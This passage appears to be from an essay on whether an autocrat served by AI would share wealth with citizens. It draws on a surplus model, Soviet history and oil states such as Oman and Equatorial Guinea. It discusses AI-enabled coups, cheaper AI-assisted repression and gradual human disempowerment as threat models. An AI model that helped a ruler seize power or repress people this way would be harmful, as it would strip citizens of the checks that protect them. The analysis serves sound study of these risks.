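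Companies pay taxes too, so the state could still collect money from whoever owned the machines. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts that this would be easy. He imagines a rich family that owns a car factory, uses the profit from selling cars to pay cooks and gardeners, and pays several kinds of tax. If the family converted the factory to make robots that cooked, cleaned and grew its food, it would have no wages to pay and no sales for the state to tax. Carvalho calls this part of an unlikely worst case and says AI might instead bring abundance and freedom. His example matters less under a ruler who owns the machines himself, as the Soviet state owned its factories.

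A weakness of these arguments is that many states already support people who will never work again, including pensioners, who get an income and medical care long after they have stopped being useful to the treasury. Drago and Laine's second reason helps explain this, because pensioners in a democracy can vote. That leaves open what would protect them, and everyone else, under a ruler who doesn't hold free elections.

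In 2026 no ruler could test this, because governments still needed large numbers of human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and most working families lived mainly on their wages. The machines in the last row of the table are an assumption about the future.

### Cheaper repression

Even in that last row, the ruler pays people a little more than 10, the reservation wage at which they stop working or revolt. Without machines he had to, because if everyone stopped working he got nothing. With machines he still has 100 units if nobody works. If he pays people nothing at all, his surplus is

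100 − cost of suppressing a revolt

This is more than 92.5 if suppressing the revolt costs less than 7.5. In that case, automation gives him a new reason to let people go hungry.

AI could make controlling a population cheaper. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which helped quell it. China has also exported the technology to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. Police officers still had to act on what the cameras recorded, so the findings don't show that a state could control its population without human help.

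Rulers' need for human help has often limited what they could do. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits how much a government can harm the part of the population they come from. Officials can also be slow to carry out orders. In 1940 Stalin had to intervene personally to make judges convict people who were late for work. He probably wouldn't have needed to if software had decided these cases.

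Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who want to take power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, any of whom might refuse or warn someone. A leader with AI systems built to obey him could need far fewer helpers, and the same systems would make him harder to overthrow.

Officials could lose from this as well. Soviet rulers gave their subordinates dachas, clinics and special food partly to keep them loyal. A ruler who could run ministries and police forces with AI would have less reason to give them such privileges. Ordinary citizens wouldn't gain much from the savings, since the privileges probably took only a small share of national product.

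As with Stalin's police, better information might spare people the ruler had no reason to fear, but it would also make protest more dangerous. Soviet leaders' fear of protest did much to keep food cheap after 1962.

All of this assumes that the ruler stays in control of his AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that he would. They expect politicians to rely more and more on AI to draft and explain laws, until even the people nominally in charge have little influence.

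### What a little goodwill could buy

The optimistic case rests on how rich such a ruler could become. Suppose he pays workers 12.5 out of self-interest, as before, and also gives them 1 per cent of his surplus because he would rather they weren't poor. The table shows the effect as machine output grows, ignoring any extra work people do in return.

| Output from machines | Ruler's surplus | Gift of 1 per cent | Workers' total consumption |
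|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 92.5 | 0.9 | 13.4 |
| 1,000 | 992.5 | 9.9 | 22.4 |
| 10,000 | 9,992.5 | 99.9 | 112.4 |

In the last row, people have more than three times what they had before automation, although the ruler keeps 99 per cent of his surplus. Even a fairly selfish person might agree to give away the other 1 per cent. But with a gift of that size, workers don't get back to 32.5 until machines produce about 2,000 units, roughly 45 times what the whole country produced at the start. If the ruler gave 10 per cent, they would get there at about 210 units. So a generation could be much poorer before a modest gift made up for the lost wages.

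Rivalry between countries might also discourage generosity. Drago and Laine think a state that paid everyone a basic income could fall behind others that spent the money on AI. Soviet rulers took the risk of falling behind seriously, and gave up much of their people's consumption for weapons. The risk should shrink as wealth grows. When machines produce 10,000 units, raising workers' consumption from 12.5 to 50 would reduce the ruler's surplus by 37.5 units, even if they did no extra work in return. That is about 0.4 per cent of his surplus, too little to give a rival much advantage.

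But some things people need may not become cheap. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, making basic necessities harder to afford even as entertainment became almost free. A ruler might then have to choose between using land for wheat and using it for data centres, and the 0.4 per cent would be too low.

They also describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence over the economy and the state. Crime might be lower and public services better. Many Soviet citizens would probably have accepted this, since they already had little influence and spent a lot of time in queues.

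A generous ruler can change his mind, however, or die and leave the machines to a successor who may not share his goodwill. *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, discusses a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources to people. The writer, who works on AI safety, compares this to living under a benevolent dictator and argues that no company, government or AI system should have a monopoly on intelligence. He points out that the United States did well because of its checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints.

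### What oil states did with their money

Some rulers already have large incomes that depend little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call their countries rentier states, and most of these states get their income from oil. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares two that were desperately poor in the 1970s and that each then had one autocrat for decades.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
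|---|---:|---:|
| Yearly resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

The comparison is rough, because Eibl and Hertog describe the Omani figures as child mortality and the others as infant mortality, but the difference is very large. Sultan Qaboos of Oman built up public services quickly. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept the money, and the state did little besides maintain its security services.

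Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers provided welfare out of fear. In the 1960s and 1970s, the rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them, and they used welfare to win away its supporters. Oil money let them pay for both soldiers and clinics, while a poor government facing the same threat would have had to choose between them.

They tested this on countries around the world. In oil states that faced a movement trying to take over the central government, secondary-school enrolment over the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without such a threat. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements had no such effect, perhaps because people who want their own country are hard to win over with public services. Countries that face revolutions differ from others in many ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the pattern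 fits the surplus model well, because rulers who didn't need people's work shared their wealth when they feared losing power.

This weakens the optimistic case, because AI could supply the money and remove the fear. Drago and Laine raise this objection themselves, and they expect a ruler who has bought off his people to return to repression once he can. Eibl and Hertog are more hopeful because cutting a welfare programme gives opponents a cause to unite around, though that protects people only if opponents can still organise.

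A frightened ruler also has to share enough wealth. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving away a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent conflict, while giving away a small part can trigger it. Payments made directly to people work best. A small payment may help people to organise without giving them much to lose. If a ruler served by an AI planner could still be overthrown, self-interest would be a reason to share generously.

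Norway did better than any autocracy. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. But Norway's example doesn't show what a ruler would do, because the country had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and voters could remove a government that kept the money. Norway also gets only about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, so it still depends on taxing people's work. Drago and Laine cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not.

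The average oil state may not be as bad for its people as the term "resource curse" suggests. Drago and Laine use the example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has $24 trillion of minerals while most of its people live in extreme poverty. But these minerals are still in the ground, and the country has been through terrible wars. Eibl and Hertog point out a subtler problem with many statistical studies, which compare oil states with other countries of the same income. Oil raises a country's income, so this method compares a newly rich oil state with a country that became rich by educating its workers. A fairer comparison would be with the same country if it had never found oil. A few studies that come closer to this find that oil improved people's health and education.

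Even an indifferent ruler might leave some citizens better off than they would have been in a poor country. In Equatorial Guinea the death rate among small children fell by nearly 60 per cent between 1971 and 2010, although it remained above the average for the region. Improving on conditions from when the country was poor is a low standard for one with so much money. Soviet citizens who already had wages, flats and schools would have had more to lose if their rulers had stopped needing them.

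Oil states are an imperfect guide to AI, which could turn out worse or better for citizens than oil has. Oil rulers still need human soldiers and engineers, and they know the oil may run out, which gives them some reason to educate people for other work. A ruler with AI might have neither constraint. But optimists expect AI to bring incomes far above $8,000 a person, and no oil ruler has been rich enough to end poverty with 0.4 per cent of his surplus. The evidence suggests that an efficient planner would probably benefit citizens while the ruler needed their work or feared their anger. If he no longer did either, they would depend on his generosity, and Obiang was not generous despite having more than enough money.
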